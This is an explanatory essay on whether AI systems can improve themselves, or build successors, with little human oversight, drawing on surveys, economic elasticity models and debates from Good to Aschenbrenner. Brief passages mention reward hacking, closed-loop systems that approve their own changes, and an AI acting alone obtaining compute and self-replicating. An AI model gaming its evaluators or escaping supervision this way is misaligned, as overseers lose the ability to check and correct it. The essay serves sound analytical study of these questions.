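# Whether recursive self-improvement without close human supervision is technically easy to achieve

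## What the claim says and what would make it true

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes itself, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". For most of the time since, no program could do a useful share of this work, but now some can. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments inside the companies that build them.

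Some people argue that letting an AI run the whole process of building a model with little human involvement is a modest further step, because a learning algorithm is only mathematics and code, and AI already writes both. Others reply that someone still has to choose what to try, find the computing power, run the experiments and judge the results, and that these are real barriers. To decide between them, we need to know what building a model involves and what each side means by its terms, because they often use the same words to mean different things.

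### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is usually built around a large language model, a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The network contains many billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Developers write a program that sets the weights using data, rather than setting them by hand.

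*Understanding AI*, an introduction for programmers, points out that collecting that data is much more complex than copying websites, because a model that learns from poor text makes poor predictions. People decide which sources to use, what to throw away and how much computer code to mix in with the prose, but they no longer do all the sifting themselves. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a closed workshop that a Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, reports that developers use language models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data and to grade answers.

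The developer also needs an architecture, which is the network's design, and training code that can spread the work over thousands of chips. Current frontier models share one basic architecture, the Transformer, but people still choose its size and many other details.

The next step is pretraining. The program gives the network a passage, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. A full run takes months and uses a large share of a laboratory's chips, so starting one is a major decision. Engineers watch the run and decide what to do when it crashes or the numbers look wrong.

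The pretrained model predicts text and is not yet much use for anything else. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. One method is instruction tuning, described in a glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center, which trains the model on many examples of tasks and correct responses. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. People choose the tasks and decide what deserves a high score, though AI helps them here too. An employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made himself. To make an agent, developers also write a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

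Finally, staff test what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and someone decides whether to release it, train it further or hold it back.

Researchers run many experiments throughout these stages. Before committing to an expensive run, they test ideas at a smaller scale, such as a different mix of data, a new training rule, or a way to do the same arithmetic with less computing power. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Computing power for experiments (experimental compute) is scarce, and people decide which ideas get it.

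Toner and colleagues divide the work into two jobs that overlap in practice. Research engineers implement and monitor experiments, look for bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas and allocate compute. At the time of the workshop, most of AI's value was in engineering. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still set the company's research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

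Outsiders know the outline of all this better than the details. Around the time of GPT-4, the big laboratories stopped saying much about their methods. When Microsoft published a 109-page report on how it trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model, the software company Arize treated the report as a departure from that secrecy.

### Improving, and getting better at improving

Self-improvement is any lasting gain that a system brings about in itself. STaR, a training method from 2022, is a small example. A model works through problems with known answers and writes out its reasoning. The program keeps the reasoning that led to a right answer and trains the model on it. This makes the model lastingly better at such problems but leaves the filter and the training code unchanged.

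AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, is a small example of recursive self-improvement. It uses language models to propose programs, scores each one automatically and builds on the best. Its discoveries include faster routines for multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that neural networks consist of, and Google has used such discoveries in its own AI infrastructure. Faster arithmetic leaves more compute for training and testing the next model, which may in turn power a better coding agent. This completes the loop, though the loop is long and engineers supplied the problems and the scoring programs.

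Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, write one round of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ ; *Φ*ₖ)

where *X*ₖ is the thing that changes in round *k* (the weights, say, or the harness), *Φ*ₖ is the feedback on how the current version did, and *I*ₖ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them, picks among them and applies them. In plain self-improvement *X* gets better and *I* stays as it was. The process is recursive when *I* gets better too. A long run of gains is therefore no proof of recursion, since a fixed improver can turn out one better agent after another. A fair test would give the old improver and the new one the same starting point and the same budget, and compare the next improvement that each produces. STaR is a borderline case by this standard: a better model may well write better reasoning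 for the following round, even though the rest of the procedure never changes.

Not everyone uses the term this way. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions of this and related terms from more than two dozen publications since 1965, and they differ a good deal. In July 2026, researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, listed how different people use the term. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, another researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Favaro and Clark reserve it for full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no help, and AISI uses it in much the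 same way.

Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has already happened, and the claim that it is easy is close to trivial. Under the strictest, it had not happened as of June 2026, when Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet". Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which a system autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which gains in the labs' productivity compound.

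The METR researchers stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. This seems clearer, because recursion, acceleration and autonomy don't always occur together. Progress might accelerate in a laboratory full of human researchers, and a fully autonomous system might improve itself very slowly.

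The term "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI changes its own underlying machinery while keeping its memories and goals. Most of the present debate is about building successors, which a system can do without modifying itself.

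### How much human involvement is left

"Without close supervision" also comes in degrees. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by two criteria. One is what the system improves:

| What improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| The system while in use: its answers, its harness, sometimes its weights | 393 |
| The weights, through training on data or rewards that the system generates | 340 |
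| The evaluator, meaning whatever decides if a change is an improvement | 318 |
| AI research itself, with AI doing the work | 139 |
| None of these: theory, limits and safety | 60 |

The other criterion is who or what checks each change. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change, as when a programmer reads an AI's code before accepting it. With a human on the loop, a test, a proof checker or another model checks changes automatically, while people audit the outcomes and control what gets deployed. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human involvement.

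Nearly all the work in the survey has people on the loop, and closed loops are rare in every category. Chen and colleagues worry most about a closed loop in which the system also rewrites its own standard of "better", and they reserve the phrase "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for it. Their counts need some care because the corpus is a sample, one person classified it, and it leaves out laboratories' unpublished work. The last gap is the most serious because the most advanced attempts are probably unpublished, so the scarcity of closed loops in the literature is weak evidence about what companies are doing.

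A system described as "closed" can also depend on human decisions. The survey describes a system called A-Evolve-Training, which ran the entire post-training of a mid-sized model for several weeks with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. But people had already made the most important choice when they set the objective and the space of changes to search.

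In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) measures human involvement differently, by how progress would change if the people left. At "adequacy", AI could just barely make progress without humans. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the humans would. At "supremacy", progress would speed up without the humans. In April 2026 she thought that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, and that agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, but she was not sure. This would be hard to check, because no company has a reason to hand its research over to AI that can only just manage it.

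### What "technically easy" has to mean

The claim that recursive self-improvement is technically easy to achieve without close human supervision combines four questions, and a person can answer yes to some and no to others without contradiction.

1. Can AI do each step of the work?
2. Can it judge its own results?
3. Do the gains compound?
4. Can anyone do it with the resources available outside a well-funded laboratory?

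The argument from mathematics and code applies most directly to question 1, and within it to the engineer's half of the job. It applies less to research judgement, which involves deciding which problems deserve the effort, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

Every self-improvement loop depends on judging results, which is a separate skill from producing them. If the evaluator is wrong, the system improves at the wrong thing, as in reward hacking, where it scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and find that self-improvement is roughly more successful the higher the evaluator ranks. Judging research proposals ranks near the bottom. In SoundnessBench, a benchmark in their survey, twelve frontier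 models assessed 1,099 proposals and were persistently too optimistic about whether they were sound. The A-Evolve-Training run was more encouraging. Partway through, candidates were setting records on the system's internal measure while the external score stayed flat, and the system detected this and began to count such records against a candidate. Chen and colleagues add that it is also difficult to think of directions worth proposing and to recognize when a question is no longer worth pursuing even though it still yields good scores.

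An AI could do every step and judge every result soundly but still make smaller gains each round, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. Economists have a formal condition for which effect is stronger. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second survey with the same main title, finds experimental systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but none whose improvement reliably accelerates.

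The difficulty also depends a good deal on resources. Chen and colleagues suggest that more ambitious work requires far more of them: a study in which a model revises its own answers needs only paid access to a model, one that retrains a model needs its own chips, and automated AI research at the frontier needs compute on a laboratory's scale. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) say that months of training and the cost of experiments could slow even well-equipped developers, though they find there may be ways around both.

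How easy this would be depends heavily on who is attempting it. A leading laboratory already has the weights, chips, training code and a set of evaluators that its staff have spent years correcting. It could immediately let agents approve their own code and launch their own runs, but it is uncertain how much progress would suffer and how soon anyone would notice that it had gone wrong. An AI acting alone would first have to obtain computing power, copy itself onto it and keep running. AISI tracks these abilities with a self-replication benchmark. A small group, somewhere in between, can download a capable model, rent chips and let an agent rewrite its own harness without anyone's permission, but it cannot pay for a frontier pretraining run.

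## The argument that an AI writing mathematics and code is nearly there

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning algorithm consists of mathematics and code.
2. AI writes both at or above the level of human experts.
3. AI research is mostly incremental trial and error.
4. So an AI can improve the way it learns without waiting for a new breakthrough.

These steps come from several people writing over sixty years, and not all of them thought the conclusion was close.

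### Where the steps come from

The shortest version of the argument is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention we need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often omit that condition when they quote him, though Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it.

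Good's argument depends almost entirely on his definition of the machine, which already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, including choosing problems and judging results. The argument gives no reason to expect recursive self-improvement from a machine that is better than people at writing proofs and programs but worse at everything else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed starting with a system of modest intelligence that improves by rewriting its own source code, for which he coined the term "seed AI". In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he called self-improvement weak when the improver stays fixed and strong when the improver gets better too. Human culture is an example of the weak kind, because knowledge has accumulated while the brain has stayed much the same. For the strong kind, he thought the main question was whether each gain reveals enough further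 improvements to reach the next one. He did not think this would be easy. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and expected human programmers to dominate the early stages.

The claim that the work itself is simple comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he described an AI researcher's job as a cycle of reading the literature and coming up with ideas, writing experiments to test them, and interpreting the results. All of this happens on a computer, so nobody has to solve robotics first. He also said that some of the decade's biggest advances look "hacky" in hindsight. One normalised the numbers passing through a network, another replaced a layer's output *f*(*x*) with *f*(*x*) + *x*, and a third, in his telling, amounted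 to fixing a bug in earlier research on how large a model to train.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a more cautious case in 2026. Citing Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, they argued that AI is taking over the perspiration. They concede that people still have better research judgement, but think progress would compound even if that didn't change, because each person could direct far more research if AI did everything else. This is a good argument that AI can speed up research directed by people, but a much weaker argument that AI can do research without them.

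### How well the steps hold

Knowing that a learning algorithm consists of mathematics and code is little help in judging how hard it is to write a better one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that everyone knows the bottom layer of an AI is ones and zeroes, just as they know a bicycle is made of atoms, but that knowing this doesn't explain how to build either one. The algorithm is also only part of the system, so an AI that writes a better training program still needs the data and chips to run it.

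The evidence that AI is good at mathematics and code is very strong. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Although a person guided the work, the high level of the mathematics is not in doubt. By May 2026, Claude was also writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase.

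*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes the joint improvement in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting skills are real. But they don't show that models are equally good at the parts of AI research that no program can check, such as recognising that an approach has failed. He cites a July 2026 study in which agents did badly at this.

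The claim that most research is trial and error also seems right, but Aschenbrenner's hacky advances look easy partly because we now know which ones worked. In at least two cases, the change was easy to write, but finding out that it was right was slow and expensive. The "bug" dates from 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with more computing power should increase the size of the model much faster than the amount of data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had been giving their models too little data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it took until 2024 for another team to trace the disagreement to details such as which parameters to count and how to tune the smaller models. The field also took years to settle where in a Transformer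 the normalisation should go, although moving it is a small change to the code.

### Checking a proof and checking an optimiser

The main gap in the argument is that we evaluate mathematical proofs and new learning algorithms in very different ways, even though both may be a few lines of symbols.

The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel can check every step of a proof. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes four checks. Lean checks only the reasoning, so people first had to make sure that the theorem said what it should. The statement was already in Lean's shared library, where specialists had examined it many times. Dozens of people then compiled the code and got identical proof files. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof contained no altered definitions or extra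 axioms. In case the official kernel had a fault, the community also ran the proof through independently written kernels. One accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The whole process took about a day and didn't require anyone to understand the proof.

Now suppose that an AI proposes a new optimiser, which is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. The standard choice for language models has long been AdamW, and it fits on one line:

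*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* · *m*ₜ / (√*v*ₜ + *ε*) − *η* · *λ* · *w*ₜ

Here *w* is a weight. The gradient measures how the error changes when *w* changes, *m* is a running average of it, and *v* is a running average of its square. The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. The learning rate *η* sets the size of each step, and the weight decay *λ* pulls weights towards zero. Researchers choose *η* and *λ* before training begins, and call such settings hyperparameters.

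A model can write variants of this line in seconds. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows the work needed to test whether one is better. It compares AdamW with ten rivals. At the time, researchers often published claims that new optimisers made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

Wen and colleagues began by making the comparison fair. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast, so a rival optimiser that doubles the speed of that recipe may be no better than well-tuned AdamW. Each rival also needs its own tuning. An optimiser called Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. They also had to train every model to the end, because the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in a run as the learning rate falls. Then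 they repeated the comparison with models of four sizes and different amounts of data. The best rivals were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on a model with 0.1 billion parameters (another word for weights), but only 1.1 times as fast on one with 1.2 billion, which is still far smaller than a frontier model.

Even this did not settle which optimiser is best. In another comparison from the same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the optimisers AdEMAMix and MARS performed far better than the rest at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues had found Muon clearly faster than MARS. They think the disagreement comes largely from differences in tuning and batch size (how much text the network processes before each change to its weights). The validity of a proof, by contrast, does not depend on the hardware used to check it.

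An optimiser does have an automatic evaluator of a sort, since a program can compute the model's error on held-out text. But that error is measured on a small training run, and the optimiser needs to know how a much larger one will perform. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), small experiments alone cannot establish that a result will hold at large scale, so someone has to run larger ones. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers on a small-scale AI safety problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

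Some parts of AI development are much closer to proof-checking. A faster routine for multiplying matrices has to give the same answers as the old one, and a program can quickly test both the answers and the speed. Google's AlphaEvolve has succeeded on problems like this, and the argument from mathematics and code works well for them.

### How much small experiments can tell us

Aschenbrenner named limited compute for experiments as probably the most important bottleneck, but argued that automated researchers could use the same compute at least ten times as effectively by catching bugs before launching a run, trying many more ideas at small scale, and developing better intuitions about what will work. As an example of such intuition, he describes an intern at a frontier laboratory whose senior supervisor kept turning down proposed experiments because the results were already predictable.

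There is some evidence for this. Lourie and colleagues think small experiments have a poor reputation mostly because researchers tune them too little. When they tried only 4 settings of the hyperparameters for each model size, they found no regular relation between size and error. With 64 settings they found a rough relation, and with 256 an accurate one. This worked with models as small as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip. An agent can easily try 256 settings, which is tedious for a person, so the finding favours automation. But the largest model Lourie and colleagues tested had only 268 million parameters, and they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate. They also expect research on training data, as opposed to the model, to need other methods.

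A gain that shrinks as models get larger may also have a cause that researchers can find and remove. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting training from smaller random weights reduced the error by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The researchers traced the difference to two effects inside the network that were masking the benefit, and removing them restored the gain. They knew to look for these effects only because they had trained the larger model. Some gains carry over to larger models without any repair. In *OmniOpt* (2026), two refinements to Muon still helped at a billion parameters on standard Transformers, although they combined less well on another architecture.

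Aschenbrenner's guess about intuition also has some support. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models predict the results of training runs, and frontier models did substantially better on it than human experts. If that skill held at scale, a laboratory could skip many of its experiments. So far the skill looks uneven, since the models often kept the same prediction when a change of dataset should have reversed it. Extra thinking time did not help, and the benchmark covers only short runs on artificial data.

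So AI can probably make checking cheaper, perhaps much cheaper, but someone still has to pay for the large runs. Aschenbrenner reports what he considers perhaps the most compelling counterargument, from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury points out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, and asks why they don't contribute more to the frontier if more research effort speeds up progress so dramatically. This is probably partly because they have far less compute than the big laboratories. A shortage of compute would also limit a million automated researchers who had to share a fixed supply of chips.

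### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that would use proofs instead of experiments to check changes to itself. This program, called a Gödel machine, may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

The program starts with two parts. One works on whatever task the machine has, and the other searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function *u*. Typically *u* is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, at time *T*:

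*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

where *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* the state of its environment, and *r* the reward at each moment. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs, until it finds a rewrite for which it can prove that

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(leave the program as it is)

It then carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, the proof searcher included.

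The right-hand side of this inequality, the value of leaving the program as it is, includes the value of waiting, because an unchanged program will go on searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, given the utility function and provided that the axioms are consistent.

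A machine like this would need nobody to approve its changes, but it could prove very little. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough to include arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. A real machine also has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, since where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either", but that seems wrong for AI research, where people adopt unproved improvements all the time. His example of an easy case is doubling the speed of a subroutine. Proving that a new optimiser will produce a better language model would require axioms about human language and about how a large network learns from it, and nobody has a theory that could supply them.

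This is why practical systems replaced proof with testing. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), an agent that edits its own code, drops what its designers call the "impractical requirement" of proof and requires only experimental evidence that a new version performs better. Testing allows a wide range of improvements that nobody could prove, but the system is no longer guaranteed to improve and is only as reliable as its tests. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria, and that most self-improvement loops level off quickly.

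Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. But a laboratory only needs a method that works often enough on the programs it cares about, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

### Objections that would remain if checking were easy

Some critics think that an AI's self-improvement would not keep accelerating even if the AI could easily check its ideas. The philosopher David Thorstad gave one of the fullest statements of this view in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the step from being more intelligent to being better at producing intelligence, which another philosopher, David Chalmers, had made explicit. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises Chalmers's argument as assuming that increases in intelligence bring proportionate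 increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Thorstad replies that research usually gets harder over time because people find the easy ideas first, and that its slowest part ends up limiting the pace of the whole process. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess.

Aschenbrenner agrees that ideas get harder to find. But he expects automation to multiply research effort by about a million, far more than past progress needed to keep its pace, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the two effects cancelled out exactly. This is a good reply to the claim that automation would only keep progress steady. It doesn't show that an acceleration would last, because even a very large one-off increase in effort can run into diminishing returns. Aschenbrenner thinks the evidence favours a lasting acceleration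 too, but whether it would last depends on numbers that can't be worked out from principle alone and that economists have tried to estimate.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it stops improving. The figures are illustrative, but the example shows that a system can work on itself repeatedly without runaway improvement. Yampolskiy also points to limits on computation. Physics limits how fast hardware can run and how much it can store, and some problems need a minimum number of steps however clever the program is. Yudkowsky replies that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the limits on intelligence were at the human level. I think he is right, and the limits matter little here in any case, since they concern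 where improvement must end, not how hard it is to start. Yampolskiy considers it an open problem whether a system can deliberately invent something more capable than itself.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to the argument's idea of intelligence in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence always depends on an environment. A human brain achieves little without language, books, tools and other people, so these surroundings soon limit what improving the brain alone can do. Yudkowsky replied that humans and chimpanzees live in the same world but have done different things with it because their brains differ. Both points seem partly right. An AI in a laboratory already has a rich environment of research literature, code and chips. But better models also need harder tests, new data and more computing power, and an AI cannot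 get all of these by rewriting its own code.

In the exchanges that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about where improvement happens. Hanson argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which people make in different places and then copy or buy from one another. He therefore expected that a single project working alone on its own code would struggle to outpace everyone else combined. Yudkowsky thought that a feedback loop as strong as an AI improving its own code would either stall or accelerate explosively, and that steady growth would require just the right rate of diminishing returns.

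Hanson starts from much the same premise as Favaro and Clark, that progress is mostly incremental, and uses it to argue against a sudden local explosion. The two positions are compatible, because AI could take over the small improvements at many companies at once and speed up the whole field, while any single system isolated from the others fell behind.

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks something like this is already happening. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he describes a research system in which many specialised tools each remove some friction, and rejects the picture of a single entity that rewrites itself into a superintelligence. His example is automatic differentiation. Researchers used to work out the gradients needed for training by hand, separately for each family of models, until software automated the work and opened the field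 to many more people. Drexler expects that research will eventually be comprehensively automated, but he says that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change and that a revolution would require removing all of them. On his account, AI that writes excellent proofs and code has relaxed some important bottlenecks, but the loop still depends on people.

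## Economic models of whether the gains would compound

Thorstad and Aschenbrenner both accept that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether automated research would outpace the growing difficulty. Economists can quantify that disagreement with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If 1% more fertiliser produces 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat output with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

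In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI research and derive a fairly simple condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Their rough estimate in September 2026 was that AI did not yet meet this condition but was getting closer.

### A loop with three links

In a laboratory that has no AI to help it, researchers work to raise algorithmic efficiency. Doubling it halves the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, the compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

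Past gains can make further gains easier, because researchers build on earlier tools, or harder, because their predecessors took the easy ideas. In most industries, the second effect is stronger. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. Progress in such a field slows down unless research effort keeps growing.

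AI could supply that effort. Better algorithms turn the same chips into a more capable model, the model adds to the research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this becomes self-sustaining when

*r* × *ε*(*R*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is capability, and *R* is research effort, which combines people, AI agents and experimental compute. *ε*(*C*, *A*) is the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in efficiency, and *ε*(*R*, *C*) is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability. The return to research, *r*, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort goes up by 1% and stays there. It depends on two more elasticities:

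*r* = *ε*(*Ȧ*, *R*) / (1 − *ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*))

where *Ȧ* is the speed at which efficiency improves. The faster ideas get harder to find, the smaller *ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) is, and the smaller *r* is too.

The product is the further percentage gain in efficiency that a 1% gain leads to. If it is above 1, each round of gains is larger than the one before, and if it is below 1, the rounds shrink. Because the terms multiply, one small term is enough to stop the acceleration. For example, an AI that wrote excellent code but barely added to research effort would leave the product close to zero.

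### What the numbers suggest

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and the staff and chips used for research both tripled each year, so they set *r* at 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Past models show how the index rises with training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in compute. A tripling of efficiency then adds about seven points. (Formally, *ε*(*C*, *A*) is about 6.5 if *C* is the exponential of the index.)

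These two figures give a break-even point. One more point of capability takes about 15% more efficiency, which, with a return of 1, takes about 15% more research effort. So each new point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% to supply the extra effort needed for the next. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

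Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. In between, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is

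1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

A loop of this strength amplifies progress but does not make it keep accelerating on its own. Suppose a laboratory hires enough people to gain one extra point of capability. That point raises research productivity by 9%. Gaining another full point would require a 15% rise, so the 9% rise eventually yields 0.6 of a point. That yields a further 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 points. The feedback more than doubles the effect of the new staff, but if the laboratory then stopped adding people and chips, its progress would gradually slow.

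Progress could speed up considerably even if the loop stayed below 1, where it is too weak to sustain itself. At 0.9, the same hiring would eventually be worth ten points, although the later rounds would take a long time to arrive. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If so, an average over 16 points understates the value of the latest point.

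The fourfold gain is itself doubtful. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* traces it to a survey of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day, from which Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. The table applies the same calculation to a range of such figures, dividing the logarithm of each by 16 to get the gain per point.

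| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 8 times | 13% | 0.84 |
| About 12 times | 15% | 1.0 |

An eightfold rise in lines of code would fall short even if every extra line counted as extra research. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

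The return to research is uncertain too. The tripling of efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI has since estimated a tenfold yearly gain including post-training and other improvements. If research inputs still tripled each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the break-even point would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%, so self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold lately, which lowers *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders don't know how much laboratories spend on each input, so they can't work out the net effect.

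The figures that companies have published since September mostly count code, tasks or experiments, so they do not settle whether the gains would compound. OpenAI reported that its researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but The Rundown AI points out that they also had more compute, so nobody can tell how much the agents contributed. If the return to research is 1, evidence of compounding would be research productivity that doubles with every 4.5 points of capability. The fourfold estimate amounts to a doubling every eight points. Newer models may well be doing better than that, and the loop could now be stronger than 0.6.

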